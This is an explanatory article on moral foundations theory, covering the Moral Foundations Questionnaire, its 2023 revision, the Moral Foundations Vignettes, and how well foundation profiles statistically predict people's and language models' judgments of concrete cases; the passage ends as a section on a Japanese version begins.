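# Whether moral-foundations profiles predict judgments of concrete cases, in people and in language models

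## Moral foundations, the questionnaires and the test cases

Moral foundations theory is a social psychology theory of why moral judgments differ between people and cultures but share recurring themes. Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed it in 2004, and Haidt, Jesse Graham and others later developed it. In their account, moral judgment draws on a few basic kinds of concern, called moral foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity (also called sanctity). People differ in how much weight they give to each. A questionnaire measures those weights with one score per foundation, and together the scores make up a person's foundation profile.

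Psychologists, and more recently researchers who study AI language models, use moral-foundations profiles to summarize a person's or model's moral outlook. A profile's usefulness depends largely on whether it predicts case judgments, which are verdicts on a particular act, dilemma or policy rather than agreement with a general principle. If it does, someone with a high loyalty score should judge a disloyal act more harshly than someone with a low score.

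### The theory

*Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Different Sets of Moral Foundations* (Graham, Haidt and Nosek, 2009) describes how Haidt and Joseph identified the foundations. They surveyed lists of virtues from many cultures and eras and looked for the ones that matched published evolutionary explanations, whereas earlier researchers had measured a wide variety of values and used statistics to reduce them to a few. Concern for the vulnerable matched work on empathy and on attachment. Fairness matched work on reciprocal altruism, the trading of favors between unrelated individuals. Loyalty matched work on the psychology of coalitions, and authority matched work on primate hierarchies, in which subordinates obey and superiors protect them. Purity matched work on disgust and the avoidance of contamination, although purity rules also mark a group's boundaries and restrain appetites such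 as lust and greed.

Graham and his coauthors call the foundations innate only in the sense that genes supply a first draft of the moral mind, which experience then edits. A foundation is a psychological system that makes some stories, practices and arguments more appealing to a child than others, and virtues are what a culture builds on it. Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023), in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic), give an example from earlier fieldwork in India. Brahmins there consider it immoral for a son to eat meat or cut his hair in the ten days after his father's death, because doing so violates purity practices tied to "death pollution". The same conduct is acceptable in Western cultures.

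The theory is descriptive and does not imply that a morality resting on five foundations is better or worse than one resting on two. Its proponents do not insist on the number five. Atari and colleagues repeat five criteria for admitting a foundation: the concern should be common in people's judgments of third parties, trigger automatic feelings, appear widely across cultures, show signs of innate preparation, and fit an existing evolutionary model. Liberty, the resentment of domination, is a candidate foundation that appears in some of the instruments below.

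Care and fairness are called the individualizing foundations because they protect individual people from harm and unfair treatment. Loyalty, authority and purity are called the binding foundations because they tie people into groups, roles and duties. Haidt and his collaborators drew this distinction partly to correct moral psychology, which had mostly defined its subject as justice, rights and welfare, and so had placed much of what conservatives and many non-Western cultures care about outside morality.

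The theory's best-known finding is that American liberals build their morality mainly on care and fairness, while conservatives draw on all five foundations more evenly. Graham and colleagues predicted this pattern and found it in all four of their studies. In the simplest study, 1,613 adults rated how relevant various concerns were to their judgments of right and wrong. The other three used moral statements and scenarios, the amount of money people would want for breaking a taboo, and word counts in sermons.

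Later work found the same difference between liberals and conservatives, but a smaller one. In *Moral foundations and political orientation*, Kivikangas, Fernández-Castilla and colleagues (2021) pooled 89 samples totalling 33,804 people and compared them with 192,870 visitors to YourMorals.org, the website that had supplied much of the original evidence. The website's figures appeared inflated, partly because its visitors took more interest in politics. The size of the difference also varied by country and between Black and White respondents. Writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), Kivikangas added that among Black and Hispanic people with little investment in politics, liberals and conservatives did not differ on the foundations, and that the review had found no studies from China, India or any African country. Political labels are therefore only a rough guide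 to people's foundation profiles, especially outside the group of politically engaged Americans.

### The Moral Foundations Questionnaire

The standard way to obtain a profile is the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, or MFQ. The self-scoring form by Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2008), *Moral Foundations Questionnaire*, has two parts, each with 15 scored items, three per foundation. In the relevance part, people rate how much certain considerations matter when they decide whether something is right or wrong, from 0 (not at all relevant) to 5 (extremely relevant). One care item is "Whether or not someone was cruel". In the judgment part, they rate their agreement with general statements, from 0 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). One purity item is "Chastity is an important and valuable virtue". Each part also has one unscored item to catch careless respondents. For example, people who rate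 being good at math as highly relevant to right and wrong are probably not reading the items.

Each foundation score combines six answers. People using the printed form add them up, for a total between 0 and 30; researchers usually divide that total by six to return to the 0-to-5 scale. Suppose Anna fills in the form. On care, she gives a 4 to whether someone suffered emotionally, a 5 to whether someone cared for a weak or vulnerable person, and a 5 to whether someone was cruel. Among the statements, she moderately agrees (4) that compassion is the most crucial virtue, strongly agrees (5) that hurting a defenseless animal is among the worst things a person could do, and slightly disagrees (2) that killing a human being can never be right. Her care total is therefore 25, and dividing by six gives a score of 4.17. The table shows the rest of her invented answers alongside the averages the form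 reports for politically moderate Americans, also divided by six.

| Foundation | Relevance answers | Judgment answers | Total | Anna's score | US moderates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 4, 5, 5 | 4, 5, 2 | 25 | 4.17 | 3.37 |
| Fairness | 4, 5, 4 | 4, 4, 3 | 24 | 4.00 | 3.42 |
| Loyalty | 1, 3, 3 | 2, 1, 2 | 12 | 2.00 | 2.67 |
| Authority | 2, 1, 3 | 4, 1, 2 | 13 | 2.17 | 2.75 |
| Purity | 2, 3, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 7 | 1.17 | 2.10 |

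Anna's profile, in the fifth column, is 4.17, 4.00, 2.00, 2.17 and 1.17. The two individualizing scores are well above the three binding ones, which is the pattern Graham and his coauthors found among liberals.

Averaging hides which items a person rated highly. Anna's purity total of 7 comes mostly from a 3 for whether someone did something disgusting and a 2 for standards of purity and decency; she gives 0 to whether God would approve. A devout man who gives 5 to God's approval, 2 to chastity and 0 to the other four items also averages 1.17, so he and Anna get the same purity score.

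People may not know how they reach their moral judgments, so their answers may not measure what actually guides them. Graham and colleagues concede this about the relevance ratings, which they describe as "self-theories about moral judgment". A high rating for loyalty shows that a person believes loyalty guides their verdicts, but that belief could be wrong.

### Internal consistency and the 2023 revision

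Averaging six answers makes sense only if the six have something in common. To check that, psychologists start from correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that expresses how closely two measures rise and fall together, with 0 for no linear relation. Internal consistency is the degree to which the items of one scale correlate with each other, and the usual index for it is Cronbach's alpha. For a scale of k items whose pairs correlate at r on average, alpha in its simplest form is

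α = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r).

By convention, alpha should be at least 0.70. When Atari and colleagues gave the MFQ to 840 people in India and the United States, alpha was 0.66 for care, 0.64 for fairness, 0.79 for loyalty, 0.78 for authority and 0.86 for purity. With k = 6, the formula gives an average correlation of about 0.24 between care items and about 0.51 between purity items. Care scores are therefore noisier than purity scores, and noise limits how well a score can predict anything.

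Part of the problem is the MFQ's two-part format. Wormley, Scott and colleagues (2023) analyzed answers from 464,229 people in five samples in *Measuring Morality*, and found that a statistical model fitted the data much better when it separated relevance items from judgment items. Answers to different items are correlated partly because the items measure the same foundation and partly because they share a question format.

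Atari and colleagues rebuilt the questionnaire to address both problems and a third, which they considered theoretical. Critics had objected that the theory ignored equality as a moral concern. Others had argued that proportionality, the idea that reward should follow contribution, was separate from the fairness that the MFQ measured. The revised questionnaire, the MFQ-2, therefore replaces fairness with equality and proportionality, making six foundations in all. The equality items include "Our society would have fewer problems if people had the same income", and the proportionality items include "I think people should be rewarded in proportion to what they contribute." A person can want merit to count and still work to reduce inequality, or care little about either merit or equality, so the two foundations are not opposite ends of one scale.

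The team cut 116 candidate statements to 36, six per foundation, over several rounds with samples from the United States, India, Iran, Ecuador and China, and then a study of 19 populations. The questionnaire no longer has a relevance part. Respondents rate how well each statement describes them or their opinions, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely well), and each foundation's score is again the average of its six answers. Because the team sees moral judgment as fast and emotional, it included statements about feelings, such as being upset when people use foul language.

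An MFQ profile has five scores between 0 and 5, while an MFQ-2 profile has six between 1 and 5. Neither can be converted into the other. For example, Anna's MFQ fairness score of 4.00 doesn't show whether she would divide a bonus equally or by effort, and the MFQ-2 scores equality and proportionality separately.

### The Moral Foundations Vignettes

Both questionnaires cover only general principles. To get verdicts on cases, many researchers use the Moral Foundations Vignettes (MFV), which a team of psychologists published in 2015. Each vignette is a single sentence of 14 to 17 words that begins "You see" and describes someone else's conduct, so that the reader imagines witnessing it. The team tried to describe everyday wrongs that violate only one foundation, and avoided overtly political content. Raters score each act on a five-point scale from "not at all wrong" to "extremely wrong". Some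 studies number the points 0 to 4 and others 1 to 5, which matters when comparing their averages.

The set also includes control sentences describing odd but harmless breaches of social norms, such as drinking a cup of coffee with a stirring spoon. These keep raters from expecting a moral violation in every sentence and show whether a rater is marking immorality or just strangeness. In the original survey, the controls averaged 0.2 on the 0-to-4 scale, while averages for the moral groups ranged from 2.0 for loyalty violations to 2.8 for purity violations.

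The first raters, about 30 for each vignette, rated the act and chose the main reason it was wrong. A vignette stayed in the set only if at least 60 percent chose the intended foundation and fewer than 20 percent chose any one of the others. The team also compared wrongness ratings with MFQ scores. Each row of the next table pairs an MFQ item with a vignette on the same foundation. The vignettes are shortened from examples in *Moral foundations of pro-choice and pro-life women*, and the last two columns come from the original raters.

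| Foundation | General statement (MFQ) | Case (MFV) | Chose this foundation | Mean wrongness, 0–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Hurting a defenseless animal is one of the worst things one can do | A zoo trainer jabs a dolphin to make it entertain customers | 76% | 3.2 |
| Fairness | Justice is a society's most important requirement | A boy jumps the line because his friend works there | 70% | 2.4 |
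| Loyalty | I am proud of my country's history | The US ambassador jokes in Britain about how stupid Americans are | 74% | 2.8 |
| Authority | All children need to learn respect for authority | An employee tries to undermine all her boss's ideas in public | 73% | 2.6 |
| Purity | People should not do disgusting things, even harmless ones | A morgue employee eats pizza off a dead body | 73% | 3.2 |

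The care row shows the difference between a principle and a case most clearly, since both entries concern cruelty to animals. Anna gave the general statement a 5. To rate the trainer, she also has to decide whether a jab counts as hurting, whether a trained dolphin is defenseless, and how bad the act is compared with other things people do. Her 5 doesn't determine those answers, so she might call the act extremely wrong, or she might picture a light tap with a stick and see little wrong with it.

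In the other rows, the statement and the case belong to the same foundation but have little subject matter in common, which is typical of the two instruments. The fairness vignettes are about cheating and free riding, and their writers avoided race, gender and structural inequality, whereas the MFQ's fairness items include equal treatment, rights and the inheritance of wealth. Every purity vignette contains something physically disgusting, while the MFQ's purity items also cover God's approval and chastity. The loyalty vignettes are mostly about people who let their own side down in public, often in front of a rival, while one MFQ loyalty item is about standing by relatives who have done wrong. A weak link between a foundation score and the ratings of the matching vignettes could therefore mean that people do not apply their principles, or simply that the two instruments cover different subjects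 under the same foundation name.

The original set has 132 vignettes, made up of 116 moral violations and 16 social-norm controls. Some later studies use all 116 violations, and others use 68. The 116 include 17 violations of liberty, for which the MFQ has no scale, and they divide care into emotional harm, physical harm to humans and physical harm to animals. After statistical checks, the developers recommended a shorter set of 90. *Moral foundations of pro-choice and pro-life women* used only 21, three for each of seven groups, and changed the American ambassador in Britain to a Polish ambassador in Germany. Unlike a vignette, a general statement about respect for authority doesn't depend on local detail, so it can be used in another country without such changes.

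### Explained variance, prompting and fine-tuning

To find out whether profiles predict verdicts, a researcher gives both instruments to the same people and looks for the weighted sum of foundation scores that comes closest to their wrongness ratings. Explained variance, written R², is the share of the differences between people's ratings that this sum accounts for:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average rating).

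R² is 0 when the profile predicts ratings no better than guessing the average for everyone, and 1 when it predicts every rating exactly. With a single predictor, R² is the square of the correlation, so a correlation can make the predictions seem more accurate than they are. For example, a correlation of 0.40 corresponds to an R² of 0.16, which leaves 84 percent of the variance unexplained.

Researchers can also give the MFQ and the vignettes to language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive. A researcher enters the items word for word and records the model's numerical answers. Researchers can also make a model answer as if it held a given profile or belonged to a given group, which is called conditioning. They do this by prompting or fine-tuning. Prompting steers the answers through the text the model receives, for example with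 an instruction to answer as a conservative American, and leaves the model itself unchanged. Fine-tuning trains the model further on chosen examples, which alters its internal weights and carries over to later conversations.

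## How a profile could lead to a verdict, and where the link can fail

A foundation profile describes a person but not the case they are judging, so predicting their verdict from it requires an assumption about how people apply their moral concerns to a case. The usual assumption is that they add up the concerns the case raises, weighting each by how much they care about it.

### The weighted-sum model

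For person i and case j, the assumption is

rating_ij = b_j + Σ_f (w_if × e_jf) + r_ij.

Here b_j is how bad people on average find the case. The weight w_if is how much this person cares about foundation f compared with the average person, so it is negative for someone who cares less than average. The engagement e_jf is how strongly the case involves that foundation, measured in rating points added per point of weight. Σ_f adds up the products of weight and engagement over all the foundations. The remainder r_ij is everything else that affects the rating, such as a habit of using the top of the scale or a bad memory of a similar incident.

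*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* provides a convenient example.

One vignette in that 2025 paper describes an employee who jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year. Suppose the vignette's average rating is 2.0 on the 0-to-4 scale and its engagement with loyalty is 0.25. Anna's loyalty score of 2.00 is 0.67 below the moderate American average, so the model predicts that she will rate the vignette 1.83. Ben, who is also invented, has a loyalty score of 4.00 and matches Anna on everything else, so his predicted rating is 2.33.

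Under this model, profiles should not help predict ratings of some sentences. Drinking coffee with a stirring spoon engages no foundation, so Anna and Ben should rate it alike. If loyalty scores did predict ratings of the spoon drinker, they would probably be reflecting how harshly people judge in general.

Researchers usually estimate how strongly a case engages a foundation from how much people's ratings of the case rise with each point of their score on that foundation. If ratings hardly rise with loyalty scores, the case may barely involve loyalty, or people who prize loyalty may not apply it, and the ratings alone can't show which. Frimer, Biesanz and colleagues (2013), in *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Common Moral Foundations When Making Moral Judgments*, avoided this problem by measuring engagement separately. They had 100 experts rate the impact of 40 influential figures on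 each foundation, then used the same figures to study the judgments of 177 liberal and conservative professors.

### Whether people know their own weights

A questionnaire score is only a proxy for the weight w. Graham and colleagues called relevance ratings self-theories, partly because Haidt (2001) had argued in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* that quick, automatic intuitions cause moral judgments and that reasoning usually comes afterwards to justify them. In his opening story, a brother and sister have sex once, in secret, with two forms of contraception and no ill effects. Most people immediately call it wrong. They bring up inbreeding or emotional damage, remember that the story rules these out, and often end by saying they can't explain why but just know it's wrong. People who cannot find the reason for one verdict may also struggle to rate the considerations behind their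 verdicts in general, which is what the relevance items require.

Still, people could be right about their weights without observing how they use them, for instance by remembering past verdicts. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, tested how well people know their weights in ordinary choices. Participants chose 100 times between two homes to rent or two films, each with nine listed attributes, and then reported how much each attribute had influenced their choices. The average within-person correlation between these reports and the weights that best fitted the choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. Decision scientists had predicted a correlation of 0.44 for homes.

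People may well know their moral weights less accurately, since these participants saw the attributes in a table, whereas a vignette doesn't list its foundations. A high correlation within one person also shows only that she knows location matters more to her than the kitchen. To predict verdicts from profiles, researchers need people who report caring more about loyalty than others do to actually give it more weight than others do. *Parental rights or parental wrongs* makes that kind of comparison for parents choosing schools. The correlations between parents' importance ratings for each attribute and the weights their choices revealed averaged only 0.39, ranging from 0.11 to 0.64.

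Morris and colleagues also found that only 40 percent of participants used a full weighted sum. The others took shortcuts, such as deciding by a single attribute. If people do the same when they make moral judgments, and Anna bases her verdict on whatever she notices first, a weighted sum of five scores can only approximate how she judges.

The judgment half of the MFQ and all of the MFQ-2 avoid part of this problem, because they don't ask people what drives their verdicts. But van den Berg and Corrias (2023), in *Moral foundations theory and the narrative self*, object that the MFQ's judgment items are also general principles without context. They cite at best weak associations between general values and specific moral behavior, and doubt that a person's values work the same way in every situation. Haidt and Joseph themselves have described a virtue as a skill of noticing what matters in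 a particular setting, and a questionnaire that leaves out the setting may miss that skill.

### Different examples behind the same words

Abstract items leave people to supply their own examples. When reading about respect for authority, one person may picture a police officer and another a union leader. Clifford, Iyengar and colleagues (2015), in *Moral foundations vignettes*, gave this ambiguity as one reason for developing their vignettes.

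Voelkel and Brandt (2018), in *The Effect of Ideological Identification on the Endorsement of Moral Values*, tested how much people's answers depend on which group is involved. They gave 542 Americans either the original MFQ or a version whose items named liberals, conservatives or middle-class people. In a second experiment, 416 people rated 30 vignettes, either in their original form or with a liberal or conservative in the story. For example, a student might call a liberal professor a fool in one version and a conservative professor a fool in another. The table shows the average change in scores or ratings for each step toward conservatism on a seven-point scale.

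| Foundation | MFQ: original | MFQ: conservatives named | MFQ: liberals named | MFV: original | MFV: conservatives named | MFV: liberals named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | −0.10 | −0.04 | −0.23 | 0.07 | 0.06 | −0.04 |
| Loyalty | 0.22 | 0.26 | −0.10 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| Authority | 0.27 | 0.32 | −0.06 | 0.16 | 0.20 | −0.05 |
| Purity | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.13 |

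Conservatives valued loyalty more than liberals did, but the difference reversed when the items named liberals. Group feeling doesn't explain everything, because conservatives still scored higher on all three binding foundations when the items named middle-class people, by 0.12 points per step for loyalty, 0.16 for authority and 0.26 for purity. Voelkel and Brandt conclude that people have different moral values and also favor their own side. A loyalty score probably reflects both, so it may mislead when a case involves a different group from the one the respondent had in mind.

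### Different facts and conflicting concerns

The model gives each case a single engagement value per foundation, but two people can understand the same case differently. Haidt discusses interviews with young adults by Elliot Turiel and colleagues. Those who thought life begins at conception generally opposed abortion, while those who thought it begins later generally did not. Turiel's group called such beliefs informational assumptions. On their account, two people can value life equally and disagree about abortion because they disagree about whether it ends a life.

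Haidt replied that the correlation doesn't show which came first. A gut feeling against abortion could lead someone to believe that life begins at conception. If Turiel's group is right, people's answers about when life begins should predict their verdicts on abortion better than their foundation scores do. If Haidt is right, a profile that captures the gut feeling could predict both the belief and the verdict.

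Many real cases also set foundations against each other. Suppose an accountant exposes her employer's fraud in the press. Caring about loyalty makes her act seem worse, while caring about fairness makes it seem better, so the engagement values have opposite signs. Someone who cares intensely about both may give the same middling rating as someone who cares about neither. The verdict depends on the balance between two scores, each measured with error, and the MFQ doesn't make people rank their concerns, so they can rate every consideration as extremely relevant.

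Clifford and colleagues kept such conflicts out of their vignettes. They set the care cases among strangers so that loyalty would not affect the judgments. They also avoided harm between superiors and subordinates, because in pretests people associated harm by a superior with liberty and harm to a superior with authority. Vignettes therefore test profiles under favorable conditions, and researchers have used comparisons between two wrongs as a harder test.

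### The harm-based theory

The psychologist Kurt Gray and his collaborators doubt that moral judgment has separate foundations. According to their theory of dyadic morality, people judge an act wrong when they perceive an intentional agent damaging a vulnerable victim. Disloyalty and impurity seem wrong because people see harm in them, perhaps to a family or a soul. In the formula, a single term for perceived harm would replace the separate foundations, and its value would depend on both the person and the case. In SPSP's *Making Sense of Moral Disagreement*, Chelsea Schein and Gray write that everyone speaks the same language of harm but sees harm in different places. On this view, the best way to predict someone's verdict is to find out who they think is harmed.

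Their main target is purity. In *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology*, Gray, DiMaggio and colleagues reviewed research from 1990 to 2019 and found about nine understandings of purity, ranging from respecting God to not eating gross things. They argue that these have little in common except the absence of obvious harm to another person. They also cite earlier work in which ratings of impurity and harm correlated above 0.86. Believers see harm even when a Brahmin son eats meat after his father's death, because they think the meal keeps the father's soul from reaching the afterlife.

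Kollareth, Brownell and colleagues (2022) asked *Is Purity a Distinct and Homogeneous Domain in Moral Psychology?* and answered "No" after four studies of American internet users, the largest with 1,312 participants. The stories came from earlier research on purity. Threats to physical health, such as eating putrid food, grossed participants out more, while acts such as selling one's soul seemed more disgusting and more likely to taint the soul. Participants typically judged both kinds only slightly immoral, if at all. They also rated harm to others as more disgusting and more tainting than purity violations, although theorists had treated disgust and taint as marks of purity. These results are evidence against a single, distinct purity domain, but they don't prove that harm underlies every moral judgment. Kollareth and colleagues also mention the possibility that morality consists of many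 overlapping rules with no common feature.

In a reply on SPSP's blog, Haidt, Graham and the psychologist Peter Ditto accused Gray's group of switching between a strong claim, that all morality reduces to perceived harm, and a weak one, that harm is the most important or most common moral concern. They accept that harm is the most common concern, certainly in Western cultures, and argue that the experiments support only the weak claim. Ditto, Liu and Wojcik (2012) had already criticized the strong claim for seeming to imply that no act can be morally offensive unless someone perceives suffering. Research that Haidt described in 2001 also counts against the strong claim. Most American and Brazilian participants said that nobody was hurt by acts such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag, yet they usually called the acts wrong. Their emotional reactions predicted their verdicts better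 than their beliefs about harm did.

Schein and Gray had reported significant differences between liberals and conservatives in only 12 percent of analyses. Haidt, Graham and Ditto answered that the samples had just 79 to 111 people and that the researchers had counted moderates as conservatives. Both make a real difference harder to detect. They also argued that if conservatives see more harm than liberals do in burning a flag in private, the harm-based theory still leaves that difference unexplained. Foundation weights could explain it.

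The correlation of 0.86 cannot settle the dispute, because people may condemn an act first and think of a victim afterwards. Researchers have also tested the harm-based theory with sacrificial dilemmas, in which killing one person saves several others.

A purity score can be useful for prediction even if purity is not a separate psychological mechanism. In Voelkel and Brandt's study, alpha for the purity items ranged from 0.83 to 0.89 across versions of the MFQ, so people who endorse one item tend to endorse the others. The mismatch between the MFQ's purity items and the purity vignettes is a more practical concern, especially since Clifford and colleagues left violations of sacred objects out of their vignettes. A religious person who isn't easily disgusted could score high on the questionnaire and still rate the disgusting vignettes as only mildly wrong.

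### Predicting individuals and predicting groups

Even if the weighted-sum model were exactly right, a profile could predict individual verdicts poorly. In the invented example, Anna and Ben differ by 2 points on loyalty, and each point adds 0.25 to a rating of the joking employee, so Ben's predicted rating is 0.5 higher. Suppose the remainder follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.9, which means that about two-thirds of people land within 0.9 points of their predicted rating. The difference between two independent remainders then has a standard deviation of 0.9 × √2, or 1.27. Treating ratings as continuous,

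P(Ben judges more harshly) = Φ(0.5 / 1.27) = Φ(0.39) ≈ 0.65,

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations above its mean. Ben judges more harshly about 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin flip.

If we compare the averages of 100 people with Anna's score and 100 with Ben's, individual variation mostly cancels out, and the standard deviation of the difference between the two averages falls to 0.9 × √(2/100), or 0.127. The expected gap of 0.5 is almost four times as large, so the group with Ben's score has the higher average in about 99.996 percent of such comparisons.

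A gap of 2 points is large. In Voelkel and Brandt's study, the slope of 0.22 for the original MFQ implies an average loyalty gap of about 1.3 points between people who call themselves very liberal and those who call themselves very conservative. With that gap, the higher-scoring of two people would judge more harshly about 60 percent of the time, while the higher-scoring of two groups of 100 would have the harsher average judgment more than 99 percent of the time.

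Explained variance reflects how hard it is to predict individuals' ratings. If loyalty scores have a standard deviation of 1, they contribute 0.25², or 0.0625, to the variance in ratings of this case, and everything else contributes 0.81. R² is therefore about 0.07. The same data could show a very reliable difference between liberals and conservatives but be of little use for predicting what any one of them thinks of the employee.

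When researchers pool different cases, R² can also greatly overstate how much a profile explains. In an experiment from *Deciphering moral intuition*, respondents judged versions of a story about a man who was faithful or unfaithful to his wife, told the truth or lied about a doctor's prognosis, and turned out to be healthy or ill. Differences in people's overall harshness accounted for only 1.9 percent of the variance, and the other 98.1 percent was among the ratings each person gave to different versions. A profile could still explain more than 1.9 percent, because the 98.1 percent includes particular people's reactions to particular versions, as well as noise and the effects of the changes in the story.

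But a researcher can predict many ratings from the cases alone. Suppose the researcher pools many loyalty cases like the one about the employee, and the cases' average ratings have a standard deviation of 0.8. Predicting that everyone will give a case its average rating yields an R² of 0.42 across all the ratings. Adding each person's loyalty score raises it only to 0.46. To test the profile, the researcher has to compare people who judge the same case, or subtract each case's average from its ratings first.

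### Correcting for unreliable measures

Noise in the questionnaire scores or the ratings makes the link between them look weaker than it is. Reliability is the share of a measure's variance that is not noise, and researchers often use alpha to estimate it. The standard correction is

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of scores × reliability of ratings).

For example, if the reliabilities are 0.74 and 0.87, an observed correlation of 0.50 becomes 0.50 / √(0.74 × 0.87), or about 0.62, and R² rises from 0.25 to 0.39.

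The square root in the formula is also the highest correlation researchers should expect to observe, even if the underlying traits match perfectly. In Voelkel and Brandt's two experiments, the lowest alphas for fairness were 0.70 for the questionnaire and 0.67 for the vignettes, which gives a ceiling of 0.68. Their highest alphas for purity give a ceiling of 0.88. The ceiling can be much lower for short scales. The three authority items in the first study by Graham and colleagues had an alpha of 0.39, so their correlation with ratings with a reliability of 0.87 could not be expected to exceed 0.58.

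The corrected figure is useful for a theoretical question, such as how closely caring about loyalty goes with condemning disloyalty. Someone who wants to predict verdicts has only the noisy scores, so they need the uncorrected figure. Alpha also doesn't reflect errors that are consistent across items. If people misjudge how much they care about authority in the same way on all six items, their answers will agree and alpha will be high.

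A reliability of 0.87 would normally describe an average over several vignettes, and a rating of one vignette is noisier. If six vignettes produce that figure, the alpha formula implies an average correlation of about 0.53 between pairs of vignettes, which also estimates the reliability of a single rating. If the corrected correlation is 0.62, the observed correlation between the foundation score and one verdict would then be only about 0.39, for an R² of 0.15.

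## Whether questionnaire scores predict a person's ratings of single wrongs

Clifford and colleagues also ran the main test of whether MFQ scores predict ratings of their vignettes.

### The original American test

The team selected the vignettes in the first study, recruiting three waves of 330, 192 and 94 people from a national online survey panel. All were aged 18 to 40, with equal numbers of liberals, moderates and conservatives. Each person rated 14 to 16 vignettes and picked the main reason each act was wrong. After each wave, the team dropped or rewrote the vignettes that failed its classification rules, and tested the new versions in the next wave.

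Raters could pick only one reason, so a vignette involving two concerns could still pass. For example, 72 percent of raters said that women talking loudly through a church sermon were violating authority, but 15 percent chose loyalty and 10 percent chose purity.

In the second study, another 510 people rated all 132 vignettes and filled in the MFQ, some before the vignettes and some after. The team excluded 94 for failing attention checks. It then ran a separate regression for each group of vignettes, with all five MFQ scores as predictors. The outcome was a factor score, a weighted sum of a person's ratings that gives the most weight to the vignettes most typical of the group. The team combined physical harm to humans and to animals into one group because people's ratings of the two did not separate clearly.

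The table gives the results as standardized coefficients. A coefficient of 0.37 means that someone one standard deviation above average on one MFQ score, and average on the other four, is predicted to rate the vignettes 0.37 standard deviations more harshly. Bold marks the matching foundation. Only coefficients of 0.14 or more are statistically significant.

| Vignettes | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity | R² |
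|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care, emotional | **0.34** | 0.21 | 0.15 | −0.03 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Care, physical | **0.47** | 0.23 | −0.05 | −0.04 | −0.10 | 0.30 |
| Fairness | 0.08 | **0.34** | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| Liberty | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.09 | −0.07 | −0.10 | 0.20 |
| Loyalty | 0.06 | 0.09 | **0.41** | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.34 |
| Authority | −0.06 | 0.18 | 0.22 | **0.24** | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| Purity | 0.14 | −0.03 | 0.16 | 0.10 | **0.37** | 0.38 |

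Foundation profiles predict how harshly people judge wrongs, but they leave 62 to 83 percent of the variance unexplained. An R² of 0.38 means the typical prediction error is about 21 percent smaller than if we guessed the average for everyone, and an R² of 0.17 means it is about 9 percent smaller. If we used the profiles of two random people to guess which of them judges a group of vignettes more harshly, we should be right about 71 percent of the time for purity and 64 percent for fairness, assuming scores follow a bell curve. Correcting for unreliable measures would raise the R² values.

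These predictions are still much better than those based on political labels. In the same sample, the largest correlation between conservatism and any group of vignette ratings was 0.23, for purity, which corresponds to an R² of 0.05.

The profiles also predicted vignette ratings better than the Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale, on which people state how much money they would want for concrete acts such as kicking a dog in the head or renouncing their citizenship. The scale's five scores explained only 3 to 15 percent of the variance in the ratings, probably because it measures what people would do themselves for money, whereas people give moral opinions on both the MFQ and the vignettes.

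### How specific the prediction is

If the theory is right, each score should mainly predict ratings of the matching kind of wrong, so loyalty scores should mainly predict ratings of disloyal acts. The American results support this in part. In all six groups of vignettes that have a matching score, that score had the largest coefficient. But eight of the 24 coefficients for non-matching scores were also significant, when about one would be expected by chance. For authority vignettes, the loyalty score's coefficient was almost as large as the authority score's. Clifford and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was too small to separate all the coefficients.

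The simple correlations, which don't adjust for the other scores, show more overlap between foundations. Across the six groups, the correlation between MFQ scores and vignette ratings averages 0.51 when the foundations match and 0.33 when they don't. All the correlations are positive. MFQ authority scores correlate with ratings of authority violations at 0.51, and MFQ loyalty scores correlate with them almost as strongly, at 0.50.

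Part of the overlap comes from the questionnaire, where the three binding scores correlate with each other at 0.65 to 0.70, and care and fairness correlate at 0.65. As a result, the full profile predicts little more than the matching score alone. Squaring the matching correlations gives R² values between 0.16 and 0.34, and adding the other four scores raises them by only 0.01 to 0.07.

The vignettes also overlap. The team found that several fairness vignettes about children or students deceiving an adult grouped partly with the authority vignettes. A person who cares about authority could reasonably judge such acts more harshly, so some of the non-matching predictions may reflect concerns that the cases actually raise.

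Another possible explanation is that some people judge everything harshly. Scores for the seven groups of vignettes correlate at 0.50 on average, so a person who is hard on cheats tends to be hard on bullies too. The MFQ's relevance items and the vignettes also share the endpoint labels "not at all" and "extremely", so someone who tends to answer "extremely" will score high on both. Regressions on the harmless control sentences would help measure this habit, but the team reported none.

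The MFQ has no liberty scale, but the profile still explained 20 percent of the variance in ratings of liberty violations, slightly more than it explained for fairness violations. Most of this came from the fairness score. A profile can therefore help predict ratings of wrongs that its scales don't name, whether because those wrongs involve fairness and care or because people who rate other wrongs harshly rate these harshly too.

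Fairness violations were the hardest to predict, possibly because the questionnaire and the vignettes measure different kinds of fairness. MFQ fairness scores correlated at −0.25 with conservatism, while the same people's ratings of the fairness vignettes were unrelated to it (−0.01). Clifford and colleagues suspect that their vignettes measure proportional fairness rather than equality. If so, a liberal could score high on MFQ fairness out of concern for equal treatment, yet judge a boy who jumps the line no more harshly than a conservative would.

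### Vignettes in other languages

In a Japanese study, *Developing a Japanese version of the Moral Foundation Vignettes*, 中分, 須山 and 山田 (2023) repeated the American regressions. They translated all 116 moral violations, replaced American details such as the former US general, and gave the vignettes and the MFQ to 564 online workers. They analyzed the answers of the 443 who had followed instructions designed to catch careless readers.

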